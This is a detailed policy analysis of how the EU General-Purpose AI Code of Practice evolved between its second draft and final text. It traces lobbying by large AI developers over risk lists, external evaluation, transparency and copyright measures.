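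The rules on third-party datasets also became more demanding. A developer using a private dataset would seek assurances about the copyright status of its contents and whether the supplier had lawful access to them, then make reasonable efforts to judge whether those assurances were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, especially for publicly available datasets, the developer would examine the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents. The chairs ruled out any duty to check every work. They also required larger companies to accept complaints from rights holders, which the first draft had only encouraged.

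Some other copyright provisions were weaker than in November. Developers had to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access to protected works, rather than ensure it outright. Protecting opted-out sites in search results became voluntary. Developers would ban infringing uses in their own terms instead of relying on the suggested promise from business customers. But the chairs strengthened the provision on overfitting, replacing encouragement with a commitment to make best efforts to prevent it. The November text already covered overfitting, although Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) treats it as new in December.

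Like developers, COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends users' rights and the public domain, thought the copyright rules went too far. It saw a few improvements but still found some measures "unduly broad". It reported that the lawful-access measure was among those that met the most opposition in discussions of the second draft.

### How the risk list split in two

The second draft's main list has five "selected systemic risks", which developers always had to include in their assessments:

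- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- large-scale, harmful manipulation
- large-scale, illegal discrimination
- loss of human oversight

The chairs moved automated AI research into the entry on loss of oversight and narrowed two other entries. The entry on manipulation no longer mentions misinformation or loss of trust in the media, and the one on discrimination excludes deliberate misuse of a model.

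A second list, headed "Additional risks for consideration", has three groups. One covers infrastructure and reliability, including major accidents and society's dependence on a small number of models. Another covers fundamental rights, including privacy, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The last covers any other large-scale harm, for instance to public health, democratic processes, economic stability or the environment.

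The draft is inconsistent about what "consideration" required. In the section containing the list, developers "commit to considering" these risks. Four commitments later, where the chairs describe how developers identify risks, developers are only "invited to draw from" them. The first wording is firmer than November's "may identify", while the second is about as weak.

This helps explain why accounts of the split's origin differ. Torchio and Goodger's European Policy Centre brief, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), dates it to the second draft, while Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* traces it to the first. The permissive category appeared in November as a single sentence under the list. In December, the chairs gave it a heading and a defined place in the process, which made it easier to move risks from one list to the other later.

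Torchio and Goodger report strong criticism that this hierarchy contradicted the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) and the examples in Recital 110. They also say that the second draft made large-scale discrimination optional, which is wrong because discrimination is one of the five selected risks.

The critics' legal argument has some merit. Article 3(65) refers to harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" and does not rank these. Recital 110 begins its examples with major accidents, which the chairs placed on the second list. But the recital later mentions the risks that international discussions had singled out, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and discrimination. Most of the main list comes from this passage. The passage also mentions harm to privacy, so it does not fully explain how the chairs divided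 risks between the two lists.

The definition itself gave the chairs another reason, because it covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that this criterion excludes harm to rights that does not come from a model being unusually advanced. The objection is to the third draft, but the criterion was already there in December. Because the wording comes from the Act, the dispute is partly about how strictly to read it.

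"Contradicted" is probably too strong a word for the second draft. Its preamble states that a gap in the Code does not release a company from its duty to address systemic risks, and companies had to use the chairs' criteria to look for risks beyond the five. But each company would decide for itself whether mass surveillance, for example, was a systemic risk of its model. One criterion also put less studied harms at a disadvantage by favouring risks that developers or researchers had already shown they could assess.

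In a box in the draft, the AI Office suggested that the lists might belong in its guidelines instead of the Code, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all developers, including those that did not sign.

### What had already softened by December

The chairs added boxes beside many of the changes, briefly explaining what they had altered and why. These boxes are unusually direct evidence of influence because in several of them the chairs attribute a change to developers.

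Developers worried that sending a report to the AI Office before release might imply that they needed its approval. The chairs therefore moved the deadline to the moment of release and only encouraged companies to submit the report two weeks earlier. If a company waited until the deadline, the Office would not see the evidence until the model was being released.

External evaluation before release became conditional. A developer would need it only for risks where it could not show that its model added no danger beyond that of models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. Even then, a developer that had searched in good faith for a qualified evaluator and found none could use its own staff. According to the chairs, developers had argued that external evaluation was too young a field for strict mandates and that such testing could become a form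 of pre-approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing, and the chairs presented the result as a compromise that matched their reading of the Act.

The chairs also cited developers' feedback that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. They wrote that they had "eased disclosure requirements" by allowing companies to withhold sensitive commercial information, but the first draft had already allowed this in almost identical words. The new concession let companies publish "similar documents", such as system cards, instead of Model Reports. The commitment might change little for a company that already published these.

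The first draft had required a company to send the AI Office the same report it used for its internal decision. According to another box, the chairs dropped this requirement after "respondents" said it was onerous and might lead legal departments to control what staff wrote about risks. This sounds like an objection from developers, but the box does not identify the respondents. The chairs also changed the reporting of near misses (incidents in which serious harm almost occurred) from a requirement to an encouragement, which they said resolved an inconsistency in their own text.

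All these changes were in place before developers' public campaign against the Code in early 2025 and Google's private complaint to the Commission that January, so neither can have caused them. They could have come from written comments or from the closed workshops, but the boxes do not show which, or which companies had objected. The two-tier risk list is not attributed to developers in the boxes either. The chairs explained it as a way to give companies a clear starting point and "significant flexibility" to identify further risks.

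The December draft did not give developers everything they wanted. Its staffing targets, SL3 standard and more frequent reviews made the Code more demanding. Civil society groups had less success than developers with the risk list. CAIDP had to repeat its request to add large-scale rights violations to the list. It also counted 30 uses of phrases like "are encouraged" in the new text.

| Matter | Position in the second draft, 19 December 2024 |
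|---|---|
| Risk list | Developers always assess five risks: cyber offence, weapons, manipulation, illegal discrimination and loss of oversight. Others are "for consideration". |
| External evaluation | Required before release only if the developer cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise. Internal assessment suffices if a good-faith search finds no evaluator. Outside researchers get access after release. |
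| Reporting | The Model Report reaches the AI Office by the time of release. Developers assess their Framework's adequacy at least every six months and share the result with the Office. |
| Public transparency | Developers publish their Framework and their Model Reports or similar documents, such as system cards, with redactions. |
| Copyright | Developers obey robots.txt, make reasonable efforts to check third-party datasets and ensure lawful access, and make best efforts to prevent overfitting. |

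## What developers demanded and what the third draft changed, January to March 2025

The chairs took comments on the second draft until 15 January 2025 and received 336 written submissions. Several of the largest developers also took their objections to national ministries, members of parliament and the press. Some of the developers' papers have since become public, so readers can compare their requests with the third draft, which the chairs released on 11 March.

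### The papers and who filed them

Lobbyists in Germany must use the Bundestag's lobby register to publish the main position papers they send to the federal government and parliament. Two papers there deal with the second draft. The papers don't include their authors' names, which come from the register entries. Microsoft's German subsidiary filed the two-page *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which it sent to the economy ministry on 10 February, according to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Google's German subsidiary filed the *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, the paper that described the working groups as led by civil society. It sent this paper to the finance ministry on 17 February, according to the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards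 für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

Both companies also wrote longer papers. Google sent the economy ministry a 102-page document on 15 January, the day comments closed, and sent shorter papers to the digital ministry and members of the Bundestag in February. It had sent the economy ministry its first paper on the Code on 23 October 2024, the day of the first provider workshop. Microsoft sent a ten-page document along with its two-page one. Demands missing from the short papers may appear in the long ones. Microsoft also assessed the third draft in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, filed on 8 April.

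Corporate Europe Observatory saw further papers, including a confidential one in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. The group does not report which amendments Meta wanted, so the paper is better evidence of Meta's attitude than of any particular request.

Google and Microsoft argued that the draft went beyond the AI Act. Google added that the draft revived "ideas that were debated and rejected during the legislative process". That is true of external evaluation, since the negotiators had left independent experts out of Article 55, but it fits other complaints less well. Google warned, for instance, that the Code would burden carmakers, chemical firms, banks and insurers that adapt other companies' models. A German ministry would naturally worry about those industries, but the chairs had already written in December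 that a company that modifies a model should have duties only for its modification.

Microsoft's paper is more precise than Google's. It cites measures by number, usually proposes a replacement, and generally argues that the Code should specify outcomes and leave the methods to companies. Google mostly asked for proportionality and "reasonable efforts".

### Paris and the mood in Brussels

The public campaign began on 4 February, when Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, spoke at a company event in Brussels. He called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta would not sign it as it stood, as Agence Europe reported in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"* (2025). Google also cast doubt on its participation.

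The following week, governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of embracing "a way of life where AI is everywhere". Commission Vice-President Virkkunen promised to implement the Act in an innovation-friendly way and said that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The same month, the Commission gave up its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI, and President Trump threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined large US technology companies.

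Corporate Europe Observatory treats these events as a turn towards deregulation that the companies exploited. The tone clearly changed, but the effect on the Code is harder to establish because the chairs, not Virkkunen, wrote the text. The AI Office gave the chairs legal advice and organisational support, so the Commission had a way to tell them what it wanted. The third draft was late, so the chairs were still revising it when Virkkunen made her promise, but nobody has shown what happened in the extra weeks.

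Some of the simplification was due anyway. In December, the chairs had acknowledged that the parts of their text did not fit together well and promised to improve this in later versions.

### The requests and the new text

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 18 commitments, down from 21. Two apply to every developer and 16 to developers of models with systemic risk. The table compares developers' main requests with the wording before and after the revision.

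| Request | Second draft | Third draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop fixed targets such as shares of engineering hours (Microsoft), and don't prescribe how to achieve safety (Google) | Dozens of performance indicators, many with numerical targets | No indicators | Met |
| End six-monthly reporting (both) | Adequacy assessment of the Framework at least every six months | A commitment to assess adequacy that names no interval, and a new assessment for each model | Partly met |
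| Don't make external evaluation mandatory (both) | Required before release if the developer cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Refused |
| Replace detailed security rules with flexible ones (Microsoft) | Protection to level SL3 | "At least" SL3 "or equivalent" | Refused |
| Cut public transparency (Google) | Publish the Framework and Model Reports or similar documents, with redactions | Publish information "where necessary" for assessing and mitigating systemic risk | Partly met |
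| Limit risk assessment to the model itself, not the products built on it (Microsoft) | Evaluation covers relevant deployment scenarios | Analysis takes account of the context in which people may use the model | Refused |
| Remove trade secrets and exact figures from the documentation (both) | Details of unusual architecture, computing power and data | Most details remain, with some rounding | Partly met |
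| Delete the check on third-party datasets (Microsoft), or limit it to "reasonable efforts" (Google) | Reasonable efforts to assess copyright compliance | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | Partly met |
| Delete the measure on lawful access (Microsoft) | Reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure lawful access to protected works | When crawling, no bypassing of paywalls, and reasonable efforts to avoid recognised piracy sites | Partly met |
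| Remove interpretations of copyright law from the preamble (Microsoft) | Any use of protected content needs permission unless an exception applies | The statement is gone | Met |
| Make large-scale illegal discrimination optional (both) | Always assessed | For "potential consideration" | Met |

Developers got much of what they wanted, but the chairs refused requests concerning some of the most expensive duties in the Code. Even where a change matches a developer's request, the request may not have caused it. Other participants may have asked for the same thing, the chairs may already have been inclined to make the change, or the Act may have left them little choice.

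### Indicators and reports

The chairs reversed themselves most clearly on performance indicators. In December, they wrote that the final Code would contain more detail than the draft, "especially for the KPIs". Twelve weeks later, they had removed every indicator and told participants not to expect any in the final version. The only reason they gave was that they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead.

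The removal of the performance indicators did not continue an earlier trend, and the law did not require it. Under Article 56 of the Act, a code should include performance indicators "as appropriate", so the chairs could keep or drop them. The removal also went further than Microsoft had requested in its paper, which objected specifically to the target for engineering hours and otherwise asked for streamlined indicators focused on outcomes.

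The developers had a reasonable case. Google wrote that the indicators "set perverse incentives", and this was true of at least one of them, which counted whether a company's review of its own Framework reached a positive result. Microsoft argued that a fixed share of engineering hours would discourage companies from automating their tests. A company that did the same testing with half the staff would have looked worse on that measure. The chairs had called the indicators preliminary and might have withdrawn some of them without pressure, but they were less likely to have withdrawn them all. The developers' objections are the best available explanation for why all of them were withdrawn, although the objections may have worked because they were partly right.

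In the copyright section, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) kept some of the indicators by turning them into ordinary measures, such as requiring a company to describe its copyright policy in a single document and to make its contact point for rights holders easy to find.

The outcome on reporting was more mixed. Google complained that six-monthly reports would keep "essential personnel away from core business". Microsoft wanted companies to report when they changed their Framework or when a model's risks shifted significantly, not on a fixed schedule. The new commitment on adequacy assessments sets no interval. Microsoft's April paper lists the company's remaining complaints in detail but no longer mentions six-monthly reports, which suggests the problem had been resolved or become tolerable.

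Microsoft disliked the new duty that replaced it at least as much. Four weeks after notifying the AI Office of a model with systemic risk, a developer would have to submit an assessment of that model's expected capabilities, its possible risks and the plans for dealing with them. Microsoft objected that training would usually still be under way at that point, so the assessment would be incomplete and misleading. The change was not a concession to developers, since it would have given the AI Office its information earlier than under the December draft.

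The April paper also asks the chairs to remove the obligation to report near misses. Reporting them had been voluntary in the second draft, so the chairs appear to have made it compulsory again.

### External evaluation, security and publication

In February, developers repeated the argument about external evaluation that they had made before the second draft, this time without success. Google wrote that mandatory third-party assessment contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, could expose intellectual property and would create bottlenecks. It added that "independent testing should be preferred", but did not explain how this would differ from third-party assessment. Microsoft objected mainly to the terms of access. It said that giving outside evaluators computing power, engineering support and largely unrestricted use of a model went far beyond the usual practice of admitting a few selected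 assessors under strict conditions. It suggested that the Code should recognise other methods, such as bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws.

The third draft required a developer to obtain an independent external assessment before releasing a model, unless the model counted as sufficiently safe. After release, the developer had to help outside researchers explore the model. This may have changed little in practice from the second draft, published in December, because both drafts let a developer avoid the external assessment by showing that its model was safe enough. But the chairs, who had softened the requirement between the first and second drafts, did not soften it again. Microsoft still read it as a mandate. In April, it asked that the Code merely "encourage" external assessment when a model posed additional risks, its developer lacked expertise and a qualified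 assessor was available. The second draft had made assessment compulsory under roughly the same conditions.

The law favoured the companies on external testing. Under Recital 114 of the Act, developers may use internal or external testing, as appropriate. When the first draft appeared, The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act did not yet provide for external audits. If legal caution or the Commission's new mood had determined the third draft, the external testing requirement would have been an obvious cut.

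The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, pushed in the other direction. It lobbied in Germany for the Code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties (Lobbyregister, 2025). Several of the chairs also came from the field of AI risk and were probably already sympathetic.

Microsoft wanted companies to choose security protections according to risk and to rely on existing technical standards. The chairs kept SL3 as the minimum, adding only the words "or equivalent". In December they had only encouraged companies to go further, but now they wrote higher levels of protection into the commitment and left the conditions to the detailed measures.

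Under the safety part of the third draft, developers would publish information on systemic risk only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation". A company could argue that publishing anything is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report. Google had called the requirements excessive and a security risk.

Developers had been making the complaint in Google's February paper since November, and the chairs had conceded part of it in December. Article 55 of the Act also helps to explain why the chairs went further, because it requires developers to report to the AI Office but not to publish. Developers are the only group known to have asked for less disclosure, while civil society groups wanted more.

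The Transparency chapter, which applies to every developer, changed less than its new format suggests. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced a long table with a form that the chairs called "user-friendly". Microsoft welcomed the closer fit with the Act, but in April it was still objecting to questions it had wanted removed in February, including how a model's architecture departs from standard practice and how much computing power the model uses once in operation. Companies could now round the number of data items to two significant figures, but Microsoft wanted to give ranges.

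National regulators lost some access in the same revision. They could request the documentation themselves under the second draft, but under the third they would have to go through the AI Office, and only when strictly necessary for their supervisory work. Neither of the short lobby papers contains a request for this change.

### Copyright and "reasonable efforts"

Developers fought hardest over copyright. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter in a paper for the Swedish government. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

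Microsoft asked the chairs to delete Measures 2.3 and 2.4 of the second draft. Measure 2.3 concerned datasets bought or obtained from others, and Measure 2.4 concerned lawful access to protected works. Microsoft argued that these measures forced companies to prove they had complied with the law, when others should have to prove they had not. The chairs kept both subjects but considerably reduced the duties.

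The third draft, in March, narrowed what a company had to find out about third-party datasets. Under the second draft, in December, a company had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a dataset complied with copyright law. Now it only had to find out whether the supplier's web crawlers had followed robots.txt, and it could meet the measure by looking at the supplier's website or sending an enquiry. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the change as one from "due diligence" to "reasonable efforts", which is slightly misleading because, as Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* explains, the second draft already required only reasonable efforts.

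The measure on lawful access now covers only material that a company crawls or has others crawl for it. The crawlers must not bypass paywalls or similar barriers, and the company must make reasonable efforts to avoid piracy sites. According to Wolters Kluwer, the second draft referred to "widely known" piracy sites. The third refers to sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as piracy sites, and says there will be a public list of links to the official lists. The new wording is narrower, but a company can tell which sites it has to exclude.

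Together, these rules leave a gap for a developer that downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books. The rules on paywalls and piracy sites do not apply because the developer has not crawled the web, and the measure on other people's datasets covers only robots.txt. The campaign group Open Future noticed this gap, and Corporate Europe Observatory gives the example of LibGen, a pirate library of 7.5 million books that Meta used in training its Llama 3 model. Such a download could still break copyright law, which the Code does not change, but the developer could remain a signatory in good standing.

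Google asked for a "reasonable efforts" standard for checks on datasets, where the text already used the phrase, and for opt-outs. The third draft gave it less than it wanted on opt-outs, requiring companies to obey robots.txt outright and make "best efforts" to respect other widely adopted signals. The draft did lower the standard from "best" to "reasonable" efforts in the measure on memorisation, which earlier drafts had treated as overfitting, but Google's two-page paper does not mention memorisation.

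The third draft still prohibited uses that infringe copyright, although the prohibition did not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence. Corporate Europe Observatory is wrong to write that reasonable efforts to reduce the risk replaced this prohibition, which appears in the next line of the same measure. The general pattern the investigation describes, of obligations turning into encouragements, is real but uneven. For example, companies no longer had to publish a summary of their copyright policy, and the chairs only encouraged them to do so. But the duty to accept complaints from rights holders, which had applied only to larger companies in December, now applied to all signatories.

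The third draft dropped two statements about copyright law, a change that has received little attention. The European Commission's second draft had said that any use of protected content requires the rights holder's authorisation unless an exception applies, and had repeated the rule that exceptions must not unreasonably harm rights holders' interests. Microsoft asked the chairs to remove passages that interpreted the law in this way. In the new copyright section, the chairs replaced them with a statement that the section does not affect the application of copyright law. The legal position is the same, but rights holders lost a statement they could have quoted against a signatory.

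Developers were not the only critics of the December text on copyright, and COMMUNIA had reported that the measure on lawful access was widely unpopular. The Act also partly supported the developers' position, because Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law, not proof of compliance for each dataset. Rights holders took the opposite view. In one of its *Joint letters*, the European Magazine Media Association and other organisations said the second draft already undercut EU copyright law and that they could not support the process unless it improved substantially.

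This makes it more likely that developers influenced the text on third-party datasets than the text on lawful access. COMMUNIA didn't get what it most wanted either, which was better public information about training data. The second draft would have committed companies to publishing how they complied with opt-outs. The third committed them only to "reasonable measures" to let affected rights holders obtain this information, with publication as one example. COMMUNIA concluded that the new draft made an unsatisfactory approach worse. If the chairs had been responding evenly to everyone who found the copyright section badly designed, they would probably have given users' groups something here.

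### The case of large-scale discrimination

Under the second draft, developers always had to assess five risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination. For instance, a biased model could lead thousands of employers using products built on it to reject the same kinds of applicant.

According to an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft used identical wording in papers submitted to member states to ask for discrimination to be moved to the optional risks. The investigation is the only source for this. Neither of the companies' two-page papers in the German register mentions discrimination, but both make arguments that support the request. Google wanted the list to reflect "risks that can be effectively mitigated at the model level", and Microsoft wanted companies to assess models without regard to the products that others build with them. Discrimination usually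 becomes visible only in those products, such as when someone uses a model to sort job applications or assess loans.

The investigators conclude from the identical wording that two supposed competitors coordinated on the details of the Code. That is probably right in some form. The companies may have agreed on the text directly, or both may have copied it from a trade association. Joint positions like this are common in Brussels, and civil society groups write them too. The finding matters more as evidence of a specific request, since both companies named one entry on a list and said where it should go.

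In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination from the mandatory list to "other types of risk for potential consideration", while the other four risks stayed mandatory. Developers would have to look into discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and if it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of their model. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said that developers would be the ones to decide what was foreseeable.

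No other group is known to have asked for this change, and civil society organisations such as CAIDP wanted the opposite. The timing is also consistent with developers' influence, since they made the request after the second draft and the change appeared in the third.

There are two reasons to be cautious about crediting the companies with this change. The chairs had already narrowed the entry in December. The legal argument for moving it also predated the companies' papers, since the December draft relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to high-impact capabilities. Small and old models also discriminate, sometimes more than new ones, so a drafter who read the definition literally could have moved the entry without input from Google or Microsoft.

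CDT thought this reading too narrow. It argued that the most advanced models would underlie a very wide range of products, so their scale would amplify existing harms, whether or not the harms came from new capabilities. It also pointed to Recital 110, which mentions international approaches that treat harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as risks. CDT wrote that leaving these risks out made the Code an "outlier at global level".

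The legal definition alone does not explain why, in March, the chairs moved discrimination off the mandatory list but kept harmful manipulation on it. In April, Microsoft asked them to move manipulation off the list too. It argued that manipulation was not specific to high-impact capabilities, depended on how companies deployed a model, and was hard to measure in the model alone. It added that the Act already dealt with the problem elsewhere, by banning manipulative techniques. A similar argument could be made about discrimination on each of these points. The chairs could have defended the difference, because a more capable model may well be more persuasive but is not obviously more prejudiced.

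The Commission's political turn may also have had an influence, but it is a weak explanation by itself. Virkkunen had promised less burden, but dropping one risk from a list of five reduces a company's burden much less than dropping external evaluation. Most likely, the chairs already doubted whether discrimination belonged on the list, and the request from two of the largest developers helped to settle the matter. Corporate Europe Observatory is right that the companies "got their way", but the evidence does not show that the chairs would otherwise have left discrimination where it was.

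### Reactions to the third draft

The strongest protest came from people who had negotiated the Act for the European Parliament. In late March, they wrote to Virkkunen that assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* counts seven signers, all of them lead negotiators for their political groups. Corporate Europe Observatory counts eight "current and former" members. The two sources may have counted former members differently.

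The letter carries weight because its signers had helped write the Act's definition of systemic risk. But "suddenly" is an exaggeration, since most of the risks they had in mind, such as threats to privacy and democratic processes, had been on the weaker list since December and had never been mandatory. Discrimination was the only rights-related risk removed from the mandatory list in March. The letter is more accurate about the cumulative effect, because no risk described in terms of fundamental rights remained on that list.

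A group of civil society organisations also wrote to Virkkunen. They objected that measures against child sexual abuse material and privacy violations were voluntary, and that the Code left it to the companies that build products on a model to assess such harms. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process. It had wanted the Code to address deepfakes, propaganda and the false information that language models routinely produce. The chairs had removed misinformation from the entry on manipulation in December, so the organisation's departure was a response to more than the third draft.

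Picture agencies also objected to the draft. CEPIC's *From bad to worse* called it a "serious regression" and complained in particular that developers no longer had to publish their copyright policies. Nina George, honorary president of the European Writers' Council, said authors could neither complain nor check whether companies respected their opt-outs unless companies disclosed, title by title, which works they had used. No draft of the Code had provided for such disclosure.

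Developers wanted different things. Hugging Face objected that less transparency hurts small developers. Small companies often build on models they did not train, so they depend on what larger companies disclose about those models.

Most of the industry thought the chairs had not gone far enough. Some technology associations said that "serious issues remain", naming copyright, transparency and external risk assessment, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. Twelve European digital associations were slightly more positive, calling the draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German industry federation BDI was more critical, warning in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)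 that the costs of reporting and compliance threatened innovation and investment.

These complaints are weak evidence about the draft, because an association that expects another round of negotiation has reason to sound dissatisfied. What the associations chose to complain about is more informative. They repeatedly raised external evaluation and reporting, the areas where the chairs had refused or only partly met developers' requests. The chairs were preparing the last round and took written comments for it until 30 March. They also planned extra workshops for civil society organisations and for companies that build products on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. In its April paper, Microsoft asked for external assessment to be made voluntary and for manipulation to be removed from the risk list. The paper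 reached the German economy ministry nine days after the deadline for comments.

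## The last negotiating round and the final text, April to July 2025

The chairs stopped taking written comments on 30 March 2025 and published no further draft before the finished Code on 10 July. For more than three months, most participants had no current text to discuss. In March the European Commission had expected the Code to be ready in May.

### Pressure during the delay

By the end of April the timetable had slipped. The Commission would not say whether it would meet the Act's deadline of 2 May. It had mentioned publishing the code in May or June in a consultation document, but Kroet saw an email in which the AI Office promised participants only that it would appear "ahead of August 2025".

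The same week, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the US Mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Kroet does not report which provisions the Mission objected to, so the letter cannot be matched to a particular change in the text. The letter mattered politically because Trump's government was now objecting to the Code specifically, after his tariff threats in February.

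Representatives of large technology firms also met Virkkunen's cabinet, her personal advisers, and asked for the simplest possible code. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economy ministry an eight-page paper on 6 June and a three-page one on 23 June, according to the Lobbyregister. It filed both under a general entry on the AI Act, so they may not be about the Code. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on the technology-industry blog Disruptive Competition Project, called the final text a test of "European leaders' real AI ambitions".

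In early July, a group of European chief executives asked the Commission to postpone the Act's rules for two years, which would have removed the reason to have a code that summer. The cabinet had heard a different request, for a simpler code that would have made the duties cheaper to meet. The Commission did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August as planned.

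### Who saw the late text

On 30 June, ten days before the Code's publication, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati accused the Commission of favouring a small number of leading US companies. They wrote that the companies had had bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Nemitz had retired that year as a principal adviser at the Commission, where he had also been the director responsible for fundamental rights. Oueslati worked on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit.

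Nemitz was well placed to hear what was going on inside the Commission. But the article names no company that saw the text, gives no dates and cites no document or witness.

Other evidence supports part of the charge. The meeting with Virkkunen's cabinet shows that companies could take their case to the Commission's political level, above the AI Office. The developer workshop that the AI Office was planning for late June is further evidence, since developers could hardly have discussed the final text without seeing some of it. But this doesn't prove that developers saw a draft that everyone else was refused, or that they got anything changed after seeing it.

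The Commission's spokesperson denied "structural favouring" two months before the June charge, in reply to a different investigation, so the denial does not settle the matter. No Commission answer to that charge is known. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the joint statement that the chairs of the three risk groups published with the final Code. In it, the chairs credit feedback from "providers, civil society, and independent experts" but do not mention who saw the late text.

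Companies reasonably want to read a document before signing it, which would justify showing developers a finished text a little early. But if the text could still change, early access would let developers object to exact sentences, while other participants could only repeat their comments on the March draft.

Nemitz and Oueslati also argued that the Commission might have done this because some officials had come to treat large companies' signatures as the measure of the Code's success, which allowed companies to weaken it by threatening not to sign. They thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, since it could give the Code general validity without any signatures and could even adopt a stricter version. That was legally possible, but the Commission would have had to impose the rules by a formal act while the US government was objecting to them.

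### Microsoft's April requests and the final wording

Microsoft's paper of 8 April, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, is useful for checking what developers got in the last round because it lists the company's requests and usually proposes replacement wording. However, it represents only one company, and a match between a request and the final text does not prove that the request caused the change.

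The European Commission describes the three chapters as "separately authored", and the requests mostly concern one of them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Safety and Security chapter, which the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the risk groups wrote. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), a vice-chair's unofficial online copy of all three chapters, contains the copyright wording.

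| Microsoft's request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make external evaluation voluntary | Required before release, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one | Refused |
| Drop the assessment due four weeks after a developer notifies a model | No such assessment. The developer reviews its Framework at least every 12 months after release | Met |
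| Drop prescribed qualifications for evaluators | A PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' experience are "indicative qualifications" for evaluation teams | Partly met |
| Take harmful manipulation off the mandatory risk list | Still one of four risks that developers always assess | Refused |
| Drop near-miss reporting | Near misses appear only as supporting data in reports on serious incidents | Largely met |
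| Narrow the opt-outs that web crawlers must respect | Crawlers follow robots.txt, and developers comply with other standardised or widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs | Largely refused |
| Test in other languages only where the developer claims to support them | No specific requirement on languages | Met, and exceeded |
| Keep the products built on a model out of its risk assessment | Assessment takes account of foreseeable system design and connected software | Refused |

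Microsoft's request that the chairs remove "limitations on how the opt-out can be expressed", referring to robots.txt and later standards, is unclear. Taken literally, it would let rights holders opt out in more ways, which would make crawling harder for Microsoft. The company more likely meant that only robots.txt and formally developed standards should count. The detailed part of its paper has no amendment that clarifies the request.

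The March draft required developers only to make "best efforts" to respect signals other than robots.txt. The final rule drops that qualification and is stricter in this respect. But a signal that no standards body has adopted binds developers only if it is technically workable, widely adopted by rights holders and generally agreed in EU-level discussions. AI companies take part in those discussions, so they have a say in which new signals they must respect.

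### External evaluation survives

The chairs built two of Microsoft's conditions for external evaluation into their exemptions: that the model poses additional risks and that a qualified outsider is available. They did not accept the condition that the developer lacks expertise, so a company with an excellent in-house testing team still has to bring in outsiders.

The main exemption from outside testing depends on comparing the new model with a "safe reference model". The developer must expect no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous. The comparison applies separately to each risk, so a model could be exempt from outside testing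 for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the Code's full assessment. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the Code came out, and the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs name as examples of the most advanced models of the time, could all have qualified. In practice, a company can usually avoid external evaluation when it releases a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but usually not when it releases a more capable one.

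The second exemption applies if a developer fails to appoint an evaluator after an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is close to a proposal by the think tank interface, which wanted external assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody. The two search periods are the same length, but that does not prove that the chairs took the idea from interface. The final text also includes the exemption for similarly safe models, which interface did not want.

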